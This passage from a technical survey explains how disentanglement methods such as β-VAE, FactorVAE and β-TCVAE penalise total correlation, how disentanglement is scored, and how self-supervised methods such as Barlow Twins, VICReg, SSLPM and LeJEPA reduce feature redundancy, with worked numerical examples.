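Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that this charge already contains total correlation. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over all images, and q(zⱼ) the distribution of one feature. Adding and subtracting log q(z) and Σ log q(zⱼ) splits the logarithm inside the KL term:

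log [q(z | x) / p(z)] = log [q(z | x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / Π q(zⱼ)] + Σ log [q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ)]

The split works because the prior is also a product over features. Averaging over images and codes gives

average KL = I(x; z) + total correlation of z + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The penalty applies to the information the code carries about the image, the dependence between features, and the mismatch between each feature and its prior.

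For example, suppose the images differ only in one standard Gaussian variable s. The encoder gives each of two features the mean s/√2 and adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/2. Each feature then has a standard Gaussian distribution over the whole dataset, so its mismatch with the prior is zero. The two features have a correlation of 0.5. The average KL divergence from the prior is exactly 1 bit, of which 0.79 bits are information about s and 0.21 bits are total correlation.

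The methods differ in how heavily they weight the parts:

| Method | Weight on information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on mismatch | Charge in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary variational autoencoder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| β-VAE | β | β | β | 4 bits (β = 4) |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | 1.62 bits (β = 4) |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | 1.62 bits (γ = 3) |

Higgins and colleagues introduced β-VAE in 2017. Its heavier penalty on information in the latent code makes the reconstructed images blurrier. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE largely avoid this by increasing only the penalty on dependence between latent variables. These two methods have the same objective when γ = β − 1, but estimate total correlation differently.

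An exact calculation of q(z) would require the code distributions of all N images at every training step. FactorVAE avoids this with the discriminator described earlier. β-TCVAE uses the M images in the current batch:

log q(z) ≈ log [(1/NM) Σ q(z | xⱼ)]

This estimate needs no second network, but on average it is too low. Kim and Mnih found that the discriminator also consistently underestimated the true total correlation on dSprites. It was still a useful guide, because the true value fell during training and was lower with a larger γ.

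### Scoring disentanglement

The simplest check is to change one feature at a time and look at the images the decoder produces. If only the object's colour changes, the feature probably represents colour. But this is slow and subjective, so researchers have proposed scores that use the known factors.

Higgins and colleagues compute their score from pairs of images that share the value of one factor. A linear classifier takes as input the average difference in each feature within such pairs, and predicts which factor they share. Kim and Mnih found a serious flaw in this score. One of their β-VAE models represented horizontal position, vertical position and size but ignored orientation, yet it scored 100% on those four factors. The classifier could identify orientation by elimination, because orientation was the only shared factor for which all three useful features varied.

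For their own score, known as the FactorVAE score, they also hold one factor fixed and let the others vary. They divide each feature by its standard deviation over the dataset and find the feature that then varies least. If the factors are disentangled, this should be the feature that encodes the fixed factor. A majority vote over many trials links each feature to a factor, and the score is how often the linked factor is the one held fixed.

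Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG), which requires no classifier. For each of K factors v, it takes the feature with the most information about the factor and the feature with the second most:

MIG = (1/K) Σ [I(z_best; v) − I(z_second; v)] / H(v)

Consider a small dataset with two shapes and four colours in all eight combinations. Shape has an entropy of 1 bit and colour 2 bits. Three possible codes are:

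- One feature for shape and one for colour. Each factor has all its information in one feature and none in the other, so the MIG is (1/1 + 2/2)/2 = 1.
- One feature for shape and two yes-or-no features for colour. The two colour features hold 1 bit each, so the gap for colour is zero and the MIG is (1/1 + 0/2)/2 = 0.5.
- One feature for shape, and one that gives the colour of squares correctly but names the next colour in the list for circles. On its own, this feature narrows the colour down to two possibilities, which is 1 bit of information. The MIG is (1/1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75.

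All three codes preserve all the information and have independent features, so total correlation does not distinguish them. The MIG is higher for the code that mixes shape with colour than for the code that merely splits colour between two features. DCI Disentanglement, a score by Eastwood and Williams, ranks these two codes in the opposite order because it measures whether each feature helps predict only one factor, and allows several features to share a factor.

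The same disagreement occurs with trained models. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) shows two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled when one feature changes at a time. The first scores higher than the second on MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) but lower on DCI Disentanglement (0.77 versus 0.94). Across thousands of models, most scores correlated strongly on dSprites and its variants but only mildly on other datasets. A reported gain can therefore depend on which score is used.

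### Better scores at the same image quality

On dSprites, Kim and Mnih trained ten models for each setting. FactorVAE's best setting scored about 0.82 on average, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE, at nearly the same reconstruction error. On Shapes3D, the best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was slightly lower (3,515 against 3,570). Neither method reliably found the shape factor on dSprites, and on Shapes3D many runs failed to separate shape from size.

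Chen and colleagues also found a better trade-off when they penalised total correlation specifically. For β-TCVAE, settings with lower average total correlation had clearly higher average MIG scores. This relation was weaker for β-VAE, where a large β also removes information about the input. Removing the penalty on this information made no significant difference to β-TCVAE, so the weight on total correlation seems to matter most.

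Results varied a lot around these averages. The better half of the β-TCVAE runs scored relatively well, but other runs with the same settings and different random starting weights could score poorly. FactorVAE's results also depended on the type of network, and with fully connected layers it did worse than β-VAE on dSprites.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested whether such gains hold up across methods and datasets. Their 2019 study covered β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and three related methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, on seven datasets. This came to more than 12,000 models, all with the same network architecture and ten features. The 2020 version added MPI3D and raised the total above 14,000.

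No method was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

A user without labels cannot tell which runs were lucky. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between disentanglement scores and quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error or estimated total correlation. They also chose settings on one dataset and used them on another. The chosen model did at least as well as a randomly selected one in 59.3% of trials when both datasets were evaluated with the same disentanglement score, and in 54.9% when the scores differed. When only the random seed changed, it did so in 80.7% of trials.

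Chen and colleagues did find a link between total correlation and the MIG, but they averaged 40 runs for each value of β, which removes most of the effect of the seed. Total correlation can help choose a penalty strength for one method and still be a poor guide to which individual model has learned the factors.

These methods usually penalise the random codes drawn during training, but users normally keep the mean of each feature, without the noise, as the representation. The large study also found that, for most methods, a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes. However, it substantially raised the total correlation of the means with β-VAE and β-TCVAE, and raised it to a lesser extent with FactorVAE.

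The earlier two-feature example suggests how this can happen. The sampled features have a correlation of only 0.5, but their means are identical. If the encoder raises the noise variance from 1/2 to 9/10 and shrinks the means to keep each feature's variance at 1, the correlation of the samples drops to 0.1 and their total correlation drops from 0.21 to 0.007 bits. The means remain perfectly correlated, so the added noise hides the dependence without removing it.

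One of the six methods, DIP-VAE-I, directly penalises covariances between the means and kept their total correlation low. Locatello and colleagues estimated total correlation by fitting a Gaussian, which detects only linear correlation. The low values for DIP-VAE-I therefore don't show that its features are independent, although the high values for other methods are good evidence of dependence.

### No clear benefit for later learning

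A common argument for disentanglement is that a classifier should need fewer labelled examples if each factor already has its own feature. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to recover the factors from each representation, and divided the accuracy with 100 labels by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio.

Higher scores were correlated with higher accuracy on dSprites and its variants, and to some degree on Shapes3D. This might be because some scores also measure how much information the features contain. For example, a model whose features omit orientation gets a lower MIG score, and a classifier cannot predict orientation from those features.

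These negative results are limited because few of the models were well disentangled and the only downstream task was recovering the factors themselves. Locatello and colleagues note that models trained with some supervision might give different results, and that disentanglement could have other benefits, such as fairness or interpretable features. But they knew of no earlier work that convincingly showed a practical benefit.

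### Pairs of images and discrete features

One response is to give the encoder a little more information, such as pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, as nearby video frames usually do. Ada-GVAE uses such pairs without labels showing which factors changed. It compares the two codes feature by feature and treats the features that differ most as changed. It replaces the distributions of the remaining features with their average, so that both images share them, and then trains the decoder to rebuild both images. The features that are not shared must therefore represent whatever changed between the images.

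This kind of help is called weak supervision. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier experiments had shown that it leads to disentangled features when the factors are independent. The impossibility theorem does not cover methods that use it.

Other researchers changed the form of the features. Gaussian features are poorly suited to a factor such as shape, which has a few separate values in no natural order. Kim and Mnih suspected that this was partly why their models failed to capture shape. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) uses discrete features and keeps FactorVAE's discriminator and total correlation penalty. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) compares FactorVAE and β-TCVAE with newer architectures, and argues for representing each factor with a vector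 instead of a single number.

### Correlated factors make independence the wrong target

In most real data, the factors are not independent. For example, tall people tend to have long feet, although we can imagine someone's feet growing while their height stays the same. A user might still want separate features for height and foot length, perhaps to recognise people with unusual proportions or to change one property in a generated image.

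Suppose that height and foot length are jointly Gaussian factors, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Two features that each represent one factor exactly have a total correlation of 0.74 bits. The sum and difference of the factors have a total correlation of zero and preserve the same information. A dependence penalty is therefore lower when one feature represents overall size and the other represents foot length relative to height, and a larger weight on the penalty increases this advantage.

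Träuble and colleagues proved a general version of this point. They assume that the factors are dependent, the model's prior is independent, and some smooth, invertible function turns the factors' distribution into the prior. A model can then match the data distribution perfectly only if its features are entangled. With disentangled features, the independent prior would make the decoder generate tall people with tiny feet too often.

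They then trained 2,880 models without supervision on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. They rescaled both factors to the same range and made images more common the closer the two values were. The width σ sets how far apart the values typically are, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The table shows their measure of how hard it is to separate two factors in the features, where a higher number means more entanglement.

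| Pair of factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
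| MPI3D: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets. Of the 180 models trained on Shapes3D images in which size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, even the one with the best DCI score mixed the two factors. One of its features followed the direction in which both factors increase, and another followed the perpendicular direction, much like the sum and difference in the Gaussian example. Scores averaged over all factors can hide this mixing because the uncorrelated factors remain well separated.

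Weak correlations did much less harm. This fits a small test by Chen and colleagues with images of faces in different poses, where the most common pose was only four times as frequent as the rarest. β-TCVAE could still find the two pose factors and did better than β-VAE, though uneven sampling made success less likely overall.

Entangled features can still be useful. The Shapes3D model correctly rebuilt images with combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. A few labels can also be enough to separate the factors after training. Träuble and colleagues took 100 labelled images, about 0.02% of the dataset, and used linear regression to predict size and angle from the two mixed features. Replacing the features with these predictions reduced entanglement from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. Linear regression did not always work, for example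 when a factor such as colour had no natural order.

Weak supervision prevented most of the problem during training. In 360 further models, Ada-GVAE often reached a perfect DCI score on Shapes3D even when the correlation was strong, probably because it trained on pairs of images that differed in just one factor. It was not given this information and had to estimate which features had changed. The pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data, so the improvement did not come from unusual combinations of factors.

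### Requiring combinations to be possible

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) replaces independence with a weaker condition, factorised support. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. It is factorised if every combination of the features' possible values can occur, however rarely. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but either animal can stand on either background, so animal and background have a factorised support although they are dependent.

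For each pair of features, the method measures violations in a batch as follows:

1. Combine every observed value of one feature with every observed value of the other.
2. For each combination, find the distance to the nearest pair of values that an actual image produced.
3. Take the largest of these distances.

Suppose that two correlated factors range from −1 to 1 and that every combination occurs. Their support is a square, so with unlimited data the largest distance is zero. If the encoder instead returns their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the support becomes a diamond. The largest sum never occurs with the largest difference, and that missing corner is at a distance of 1 from the nearest point of the diamond. A covariance penalty would favour the sum and difference if the factors had equal variances, but this measure favours the factors themselves.

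The weaker condition, factorised support, no longer penalises the correct solution, but some incorrect solutions also satisfy it. Independent features always have a factorised support, so the false solutions from Darmois's construction meet the condition. It also cannot distinguish Gaussian factors from their sum and difference, because Gaussian factors have unlimited support. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they still rely on the built-in preferences of the encoder and decoder. Like a dependence penalty, the support penalty also needs a reconstruction loss or a similar term.

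In experiments with more than 20,000 models on three benchmarks with up to 14 correlation settings, adding the support penalty to existing methods improved DCI Disentanglement by up to 61%. It also improved accuracy by up to 28% in classification tasks where the factors' distribution shifted between training and testing. The method applies the condition only to pairs of features, because no realistic dataset contains every combination of many factors.

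### Recent alternatives to independence

Work from 2025 and 2026 has moved further away from defining disentanglement as statistical independence. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) define factors by how they act on the image. Their conditions do not change when some combinations of factors become more common. They prove that each condition identifies the factors, or groups of them, even when the factors are dependent and mixed nonlinearly.

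*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) also allows dependent factors. It assumes that small changes in different factors alter the image in perpendicular directions. The paper presents its result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The result doesn't contradict the theorem by Locatello and colleagues, because that theorem allows any decoder. It shows that restricting the decoder can make unsupervised disentanglement possible, which assuming independent factors cannot do.

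*Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) argues that some factors cause others and that an independence penalty suppresses these relations. It instead assumes that each factor is a function of its causes plus noise, and explores how far this assumption can replace labels.

With labels, researchers can use a weaker requirement, that features be independent only among images with the same attribute value. Suppose half of the images show cows and half camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. Animal and background then share 0.53 bits of information. Features that identify the animal and features that identify the background must share at least that much, so forcing them to be fully independent destroys information about at least one attribute. The weaker requirement avoids this because, among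 cows for example, the animal features need only reveal nothing more about the background. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) builds on methods that use this requirement and addresses the harder case where an attribute has hidden subtypes that are themselves correlated with other attributes.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) uses no dependence penalty. It mixes features from different images and trains the model so that the mixtures decode to valid images. On Shapes3D, its FactorVAE score was 0.975 with independent factors and between 0.930 and 0.997 with one to three correlated pairs. DCI dropped slightly, from 0.837 to about 0.80. The correlation setting was σ = 0.1, which would be stronger than any Träuble and colleagues used if σ means the same thing in both papers. This is good evidence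 that a method can disentangle factors without making its features independent, although it comes from three runs per setting on one synthetic dataset.

### ADM on Clevr-4

De Plaen and colleagues used an independence penalty for a different purpose. A classifier can learn to recognise shapes without representing colour. If its features must also be independent, they cannot all encode the shape, so some of them might represent other properties.

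One network was trained on the shape labels of Clevr-4 with an ordinary classification loss, and another with the ADM penalty added. Both encoders were then frozen, and images were classified by their nearest neighbours in feature space, separately for each of the four factors. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| | Classification loss only | With ADM |
|---|---|---|
| shape | 100.0% | 99.9% |
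| texture | 25.0% | 81.8% |
| colour | 16.4% | 98.9% |
| number of objects | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| squared distance correlation | 0.409 | 0.038 |

Dependence between the features dropped sharply, and the encoder retained far more information about texture and colour without losing information about shape. Ten equally likely shapes provide only 3.3 bits, so the encoder has to draw any further variation from other properties of the image to keep its features independent and above ADM's variance floor. The penalty does not specify which properties, and the encoder did not retain more information about the number of objects.

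The comparison does not show how much of the gain requires nonlinear independence. The baseline had neither the dependence penalty nor the variance floor, and no Clevr-4 model used a simple covariance penalty. A model with that penalty might also have learned colour.

The experiment also does not measure disentanglement. The nearest-neighbour classifier uses all the features together, so it could succeed even if colour were spread across many of them. De Plaen and colleagues distinguish independence from disentanglement, because disentangled concepts may be dependent. They motivate the method with a classifier that mistakes a red triangle for a red square because it has learned only colour, but the Clevr-4 test did not hold out any combinations of shape and colour. The test shows that the features support new classification tasks, but it does not show that the shape classifier works better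 on unfamiliar objects.

Clevr-4 also samples its four factors independently, so an encoder can represent all of them exactly and still have independent features. If most cubes in the training images were red, exact features for shape and colour would be dependent, and the penalty would push the encoder to represent the two less exactly or mix them.

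## Self-supervised learning benchmarks on natural images

Photographs do not come with a list of true factors, so researchers judge an encoder trained on them by how useful its features are. The usual benchmark is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The encoder learns from the photographs without their labels. Researchers then freeze it and train a linear classifier to predict each photograph's class from the encoder's features. This classifier is called a linear probe and is unrelated to ADM's probe networks. Its accuracy on new photographs measures how useful the features are for linear classification. To find out whether accuracy is related to dependence between the features, a study must measure dependence separately.

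### Agreement and collapse

Most of these methods start from two altered views of each photograph. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) randomly crops and resizes the photograph for each view, and sometimes also flips it, changes its colours, turns it grey or blurs it. The encoder learns to give both views the same features, on the assumption that these alterations don't change what the photograph shows.

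An encoder can achieve perfect agreement by returning the same constants for every photograph, a failure called complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the features vary, but many of them repeat the same information.

Methods differ mainly in how they prevent collapse. SimCLR pushes the features of different photographs apart. BYOL treats the two views differently, with an extra predictor network on one side and a slowly changing copy of the encoder on the other. Barlow Twins, VICReg and whitening stop features from repeating one another. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) calls these three "information maximization" methods, because decorrelating the features indirectly increases the information they carry.

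### Barlow Twins

Barlow Twins encodes a batch of photographs twice, once for each view, and centres every feature to have mean zero over the batch. It then correlates each feature in view A with each feature in view B:

Cᵢⱼ = Σ zᵢᴬ zⱼᴮ / √(Σ (zᵢᴬ)² · Σ (zⱼᴮ)²)

The sums run over the photographs in the batch. The loss pushes this cross-correlation matrix towards the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

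loss = Σ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ² (the second sum covers all i ≠ j)

The first part is the invariance term, which is zero when every feature is perfectly correlated across the two views. The second is the redundancy reduction term, which is zero when no feature is correlated with a different one. Here is an illustrative matrix for two features:

| | Feature 1, view B | Feature 2, view B |
|---|---|---|
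| Feature 1, view A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Feature 2, view A | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The invariance term is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The squared off-diagonal entries add up to 0.32, and multiplying by λ = 0.005, the value that worked best for Zbontar and colleagues, gives a redundancy term of 0.0016. This term is small in the example, but their network has 8,192 outputs, so there are 8,191 off-diagonal entries for every diagonal one. At that size, off-diagonal correlations of about 0.016 add as much to the loss as diagonal entries of 0.9.

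Neither kind of collapse minimises this loss. A constant feature has no variation to correlate, so its diagonal entry cannot be 1. If two features are copies of each other, all four entries for that pair can be 1, which satisfies the invariance term but makes their redundancy as large as possible.

The encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 output features. A three-layer projector network maps these to the 8,192 numbers used to compute the loss. After training, researchers discard the projector and use the 2,048 features. The loss therefore does not directly decorrelate the features used by the linear probe.

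After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training photographs), Barlow Twins reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR, 74.3% for BYOL, and 76.5% for the same type of network trained with labels. When only 1% of the labels were available for further training, Barlow Twins reached 55.0%, compared with 25.4% for a network trained on those labels alone.

Zbontar and colleagues also tested parts of the loss separately in shorter runs of 300 epochs. The invariance term, which rewards agreement between views, still reached 57.3% accuracy alone, probably because scaling each feature by its variation already prevents constant features, though not duplicate ones. Adding the redundancy term raised accuracy to 71.4%. The redundancy term alone gave 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

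### VICReg and whitening

VICReg has three separate terms, which Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, write out:

- The variance term penalises any feature whose standard deviation over the batch falls below a threshold.
- The invariance term is the average squared distance between the features of the two views.
- The covariance term is the sum of squared covariances between different features, divided by the number of features.

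Barlow Twins measures agreement and redundancy with one matrix that compares the two views. VICReg calculates covariances within each view, so only its invariance term compares the two views. Because VICReg leaves the features at their original scale, without the variance term an encoder could reduce both other terms to zero by shrinking every feature to a constant. VICReg reaches 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

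Song and colleagues use a modified version in reinforcement learning, where an encoder learns to predict the next state of its environment. They keep the features' means because they found subtracting them removes information about the environment's overall dynamics.

W-MSE replaces the penalty with an exact constraint by whitening each batch before comparing the two views. It needs no weight λ, because the encoder cannot increase agreement between the views by letting features correlate. Zbontar and colleagues cite an accuracy of 66.3% for W-MSE, which suggests that exact decorrelation is not what makes Barlow Twins work well. They left open whether a better version of whitening could match Barlow Twins.

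### How much of Barlow's idea remains

Zbontar and colleagues describe Barlow's goal as a factorial code, but their loss removes only linear correlation between pairs of features. Suppose a and b are independent features, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third feature is their product, ab. If both views give the same values, the cross-correlation matrix is the identity and the loss is zero, even though any two of the features determine the third.

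The standard projector cannot produce independent continuous features. It computes 8,192 outputs from 2,048 numbers with a piecewise linear function, so the outputs lie on a surface of at most 2,048 dimensions, whereas independent features with densities would vary in all 8,192. The outputs can still be uncorrelated, as x and x² are when x is distributed symmetrically around zero. Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of outputs that Zbontar and colleagues tested, so the dependence that comes with a wide output apparently does not hurt accuracy.

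Barlow also wanted a reversible code, but the invariance term trains the encoder to discard whatever differs between views, such as the position of the crop or the exact colours. Barlow called this selective coding and distinguished it from redundancy reduction. Zbontar and colleagues justify their loss with the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep information about the photograph and as little as possible about the alterations made to it. What the encoder learns therefore depends heavily on which alterations the designer chooses, and accuracy dropped when Zbontar and colleagues removed some of them.

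### Measuring redundancy beyond pairs

Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, asked whether removing more than pairwise correlation would improve accuracy. They defined three measures for features with mean 0 and variance 1:

- Average absolute covariance (AAC) is the average size of the correlation between two features, over all pairs.
- Linear redundancy (LR) is the share of a feature's variance that the best linear combination of all the other features explains, averaged over features.
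- Nonlinear redundancy (NLR) is the same share when a neural network makes the prediction.

For feature j, the second and third measures are

1 − min E[(F(x₋ⱼ) − xⱼ)²]

where x₋ⱼ stands for all the other features, and F is a linear function for LR and a neural network for NLR.

Suppose 100 features are independent and a 101st is their sum, rescaled to variance 1. Each of the 100 has a correlation of only 0.1 with the sum, and the AAC is about 0.002. But any of the 101 features can be calculated exactly from the others, so the LR is 1. Averaging over pairs can therefore make a completely redundant set of features look almost uncorrelated.

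Zollikofer and colleagues prove that

AAC ≤ √LR ≤ √NLR ≤ 1

It follows that zero nonlinear redundancy implies zero linear redundancy. The reverse is false. Let X and Y be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let Z = (X² − Y²)/2. All three are uncorrelated, so the linear redundancy is zero, but X and Y determine Z, so the nonlinear redundancy is not. Their proof of Corollary 3.5 is this counterexample, so the corollary makes sense only if it is read as saying that the reverse is false.

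The proof gives the NLR of this example as 1, but the correct value is 1/3. X and Z determine Y² but not the sign of Y, so the best prediction of Y is zero. The same is true of X, which leaves Z as the only predictable feature. Like predictability minimisation, NLR therefore detects only dependence that changes a feature's expected value.

### Predictability minimisation with hidden features

The same paper introduced a training method, Self-Supervised Learning with Predictability Minimization (SSLPM). It keeps the invariance term of Barlow Twins but replaces the redundancy term with a prediction game:

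1. Encode both views and standardise the projector's outputs.
2. Hide each output with probability 1/2, separately for every photograph.
3. Train one predictor to fill in the hidden outputs from the visible ones.
4. Update the encoder to increase the predictor's error while keeping the two views in agreement.

The original game needs a separate predictor for each feature. Hiding features at random lets one network do the work of all of them.

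Zollikofer and colleagues compared three predictors. The first is linear, and ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) gives its best weights directly, without gradient descent. The other two learn by gradient descent. One has a single layer and is also linear, while the other has three layers and can make nonlinear predictions. The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All encoders were ResNet-18 networks, which are smaller than ResNet-50.

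| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSLPM, linear predictor solved exactly | 92.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| SSLPM, one-layer trained predictor | 90.4% | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| SSLPM, three-layer trained predictor | 86.7% | 47.7% | 64.3% |
| no redundancy penalty | 77.7% | 34.1% | 50.8% |
| Barlow Twins | 92.2% | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| VICReg | 91.7% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| BYOL | 93.0% | 71.0% | 76.1% |

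Every form of the penalty did far better than no penalty, and the exact linear version did about as well as Barlow Twins. The three-layer predictor gave the worst results of the three, although it should have been able to find more dependence.

This doesn't show that removing nonlinear dependence is harmful, because the game failed to achieve its aim when the predictor had two or more layers. The trained encoders had more redundancy left than with a one-layer predictor. The way the predictor is trained also matters considerably, since even the two linear versions differ by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10. Zollikofer and colleagues chose the settings for the trained predictors on CIFAR-10 and reused them on the other two datasets, which may partly explain the larger drops there.

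### Less redundancy and higher accuracy

For Barlow Twins and the exact linear version of SSLPM, encoders with lower linear redundancy had higher accuracy on all three datasets (p < 0.01). For the other two measures, accuracy seemed to peak at an intermediate level of redundancy.

A heavier penalty does not reliably reduce redundancy in the features of the encoder's final layer, because it does not act on them directly. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of SSLPM fell sharply when the penalty weight λ exceeded 0.25, although the predictor's error kept rising. At such weights, training sacrifices agreement between views to make the outputs less predictable. A deeper projector did reduce both linear and nonlinear redundancy in the final-layer features.

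The link is much weaker across methods. Linear redundancy had no detectable relation to accuracy on CIFAR-10 (p = 0.79) or CIFAR-100 (p = 0.93). On ImageNet-100, less redundant encoders were more accurate (p < 0.05 for both linear and nonlinear redundancy).

Zollikofer and colleagues infer that good methods reduce redundancy implicitly, because every method that beat SSLPM also had less redundancy, but the evidence for this comes mostly from BYOL. Of the other three methods that beat SSLPM, Barlow Twins and VICReg reduce redundancy explicitly, so they are no evidence for an implicit effect. The third, NNCLR, is related to SimCLR and beat SSLPM only on ImageNet-100, by 0.05 points, when SSLPM's standard deviation between runs was 0.31. When the researchers trained a new linear probe on the frozen encoders, SSLPM outperformed both NNCLR and VICReg.

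### ADM on ImageNet

De Plaen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ADM's penalty and a term for the squared distance between the representations of different views. They compared it with published methods and measured the distance correlation between each feature and all the other features jointly. MoCo, like SimCLR, pushes the representations of different photographs apart, and DINO trains one network to match the output of another.

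| Method | Accuracy | Squared distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 60.6% | 0.111 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% | 0.128 |
| VICReg | 73.2% | 0.130 |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 0.145 |
| DINO | 75.3% | 0.490 |
| ADM | 65.3% | 0.022 |

ADM's features were much less dependent than those of any other method, but its accuracy was 7.9 points below that of Barlow Twins and VICReg. Among the other five methods, accuracy never fell as dependence rose, and DINO had by far the most dependent features and the highest accuracy. The pattern on ImageNet-100 was the reverse. The five methods differ in so many ways that this order may be a coincidence, but the results show that high accuracy does not require low dependence.

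ADM trained for 300 epochs, whereas Barlow Twins reached 73.2% after 1,000. At 300 epochs Barlow Twins had 71.4%, so the gap at equal training length is 6.1 points. The setups also differed in other ways, including the width of the projector's output, which was 512 for ADM and 8,192 for Barlow Twins. Since a wider output improved Barlow Twins' results, some of the gap may be unrelated to dependence. A run with ADM's setup and a simple covariance penalty would show whether the gap comes from the setup or from the way dependence is penalised.

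Because this run used no probe networks, it tests only mean independence and leaves open how the full method would perform.

### Independent features can be hard to read

De Plaen and colleagues suggest that the encoder may have kept the relevant information in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. They describe a trade-off between compression and accessibility.

The features a, b and ab from the earlier example show how this could happen. Suppose photographs belong to one class when a and b are equal and another when they differ. A linear classifier that receives only a and b can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If it also receives ab, it can classify all four correctly, because ab is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The extra feature adds no information and raises total correlation from 0 to 1 bit, but it supplies the product of a and b, which a linear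 classifier cannot compute.

Barlow Twins allows a representation to contain the product ab alongside a and b, because ab is uncorrelated with each of them. ADM penalises ab because a predictor can calculate it from a and b. A decorrelation loss may therefore work well partly because it allows this kind of dependence.

The explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, a nonlinear classifier trained on the frozen features should close much of the gap between ADM and Barlow Twins. If the gap stayed the same, the encoder would probably have lost the information. De Plaen and colleagues expect nearest-neighbour classification to suffer too, since it also relies on the geometry of the features. Yet on Clevr-4, nearest-neighbour classification recognised colour almost perfectly from ADM's features. Independent features are therefore not always hard to classify, though this result may be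 due to the independence of Clevr-4's own factors.

The results for SSLPM's three-layer predictor are also inconclusive. Its encoders and ADM both lost accuracy, although the encoders kept more redundancy and ADM removed it.

### Gaussian features without an adversary

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) avoids the adversarial game by choosing a target distribution for the features. The target is an isotropic Gaussian, under which the features are independent standard Gaussian variables. The method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts the features of one view from those of another.

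Part of their argument is that, for a given total variance, features with equal variances are best for a linear probe when the task is unknown. When a probe learns from noisy labels by least squares, the total variance of its weights is proportional to the sum of 1/variance over the uncorrelated directions of the features. Two directions with variance 1 give a sum of 2. Variances of 1.8 and 0.2 have the same total but give a sum of about 5.6, so the total variance of the weights is almost three times as large.

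This does not require a Gaussian. To justify the Gaussian, Balestriero and LeCun analyse classifiers that average the labels of nearby examples. They prove that, under some regularity conditions and with total variance fixed, only the isotropic Gaussian minimises a measure of these classifiers' bias. This result concerns the worst case over all tasks. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that real tasks have structure and can benefit from features that vary more in some directions than others.

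Comparing distributions with hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so LeJEPA compares them one direction at a time. Its penalty, Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg), works as follows:

1. Draw random directions in feature space, with new ones at every training step.
2. Project the batch onto each direction, which gives one number per photograph.
3. Measure how far these numbers are from a standard Gaussian distribution.
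4. Average the result over the directions.

The third step uses the Epps–Pulley test, which compares characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable h is φ(t) = E[exp(ith)], where i is the imaginary unit, and it determines the distribution of h completely. For a standard Gaussian it is exp(−t²/2), so the test calculates

N ∫ |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

from the N photographs in the batch, with a weight w(t) that keeps the integral finite.

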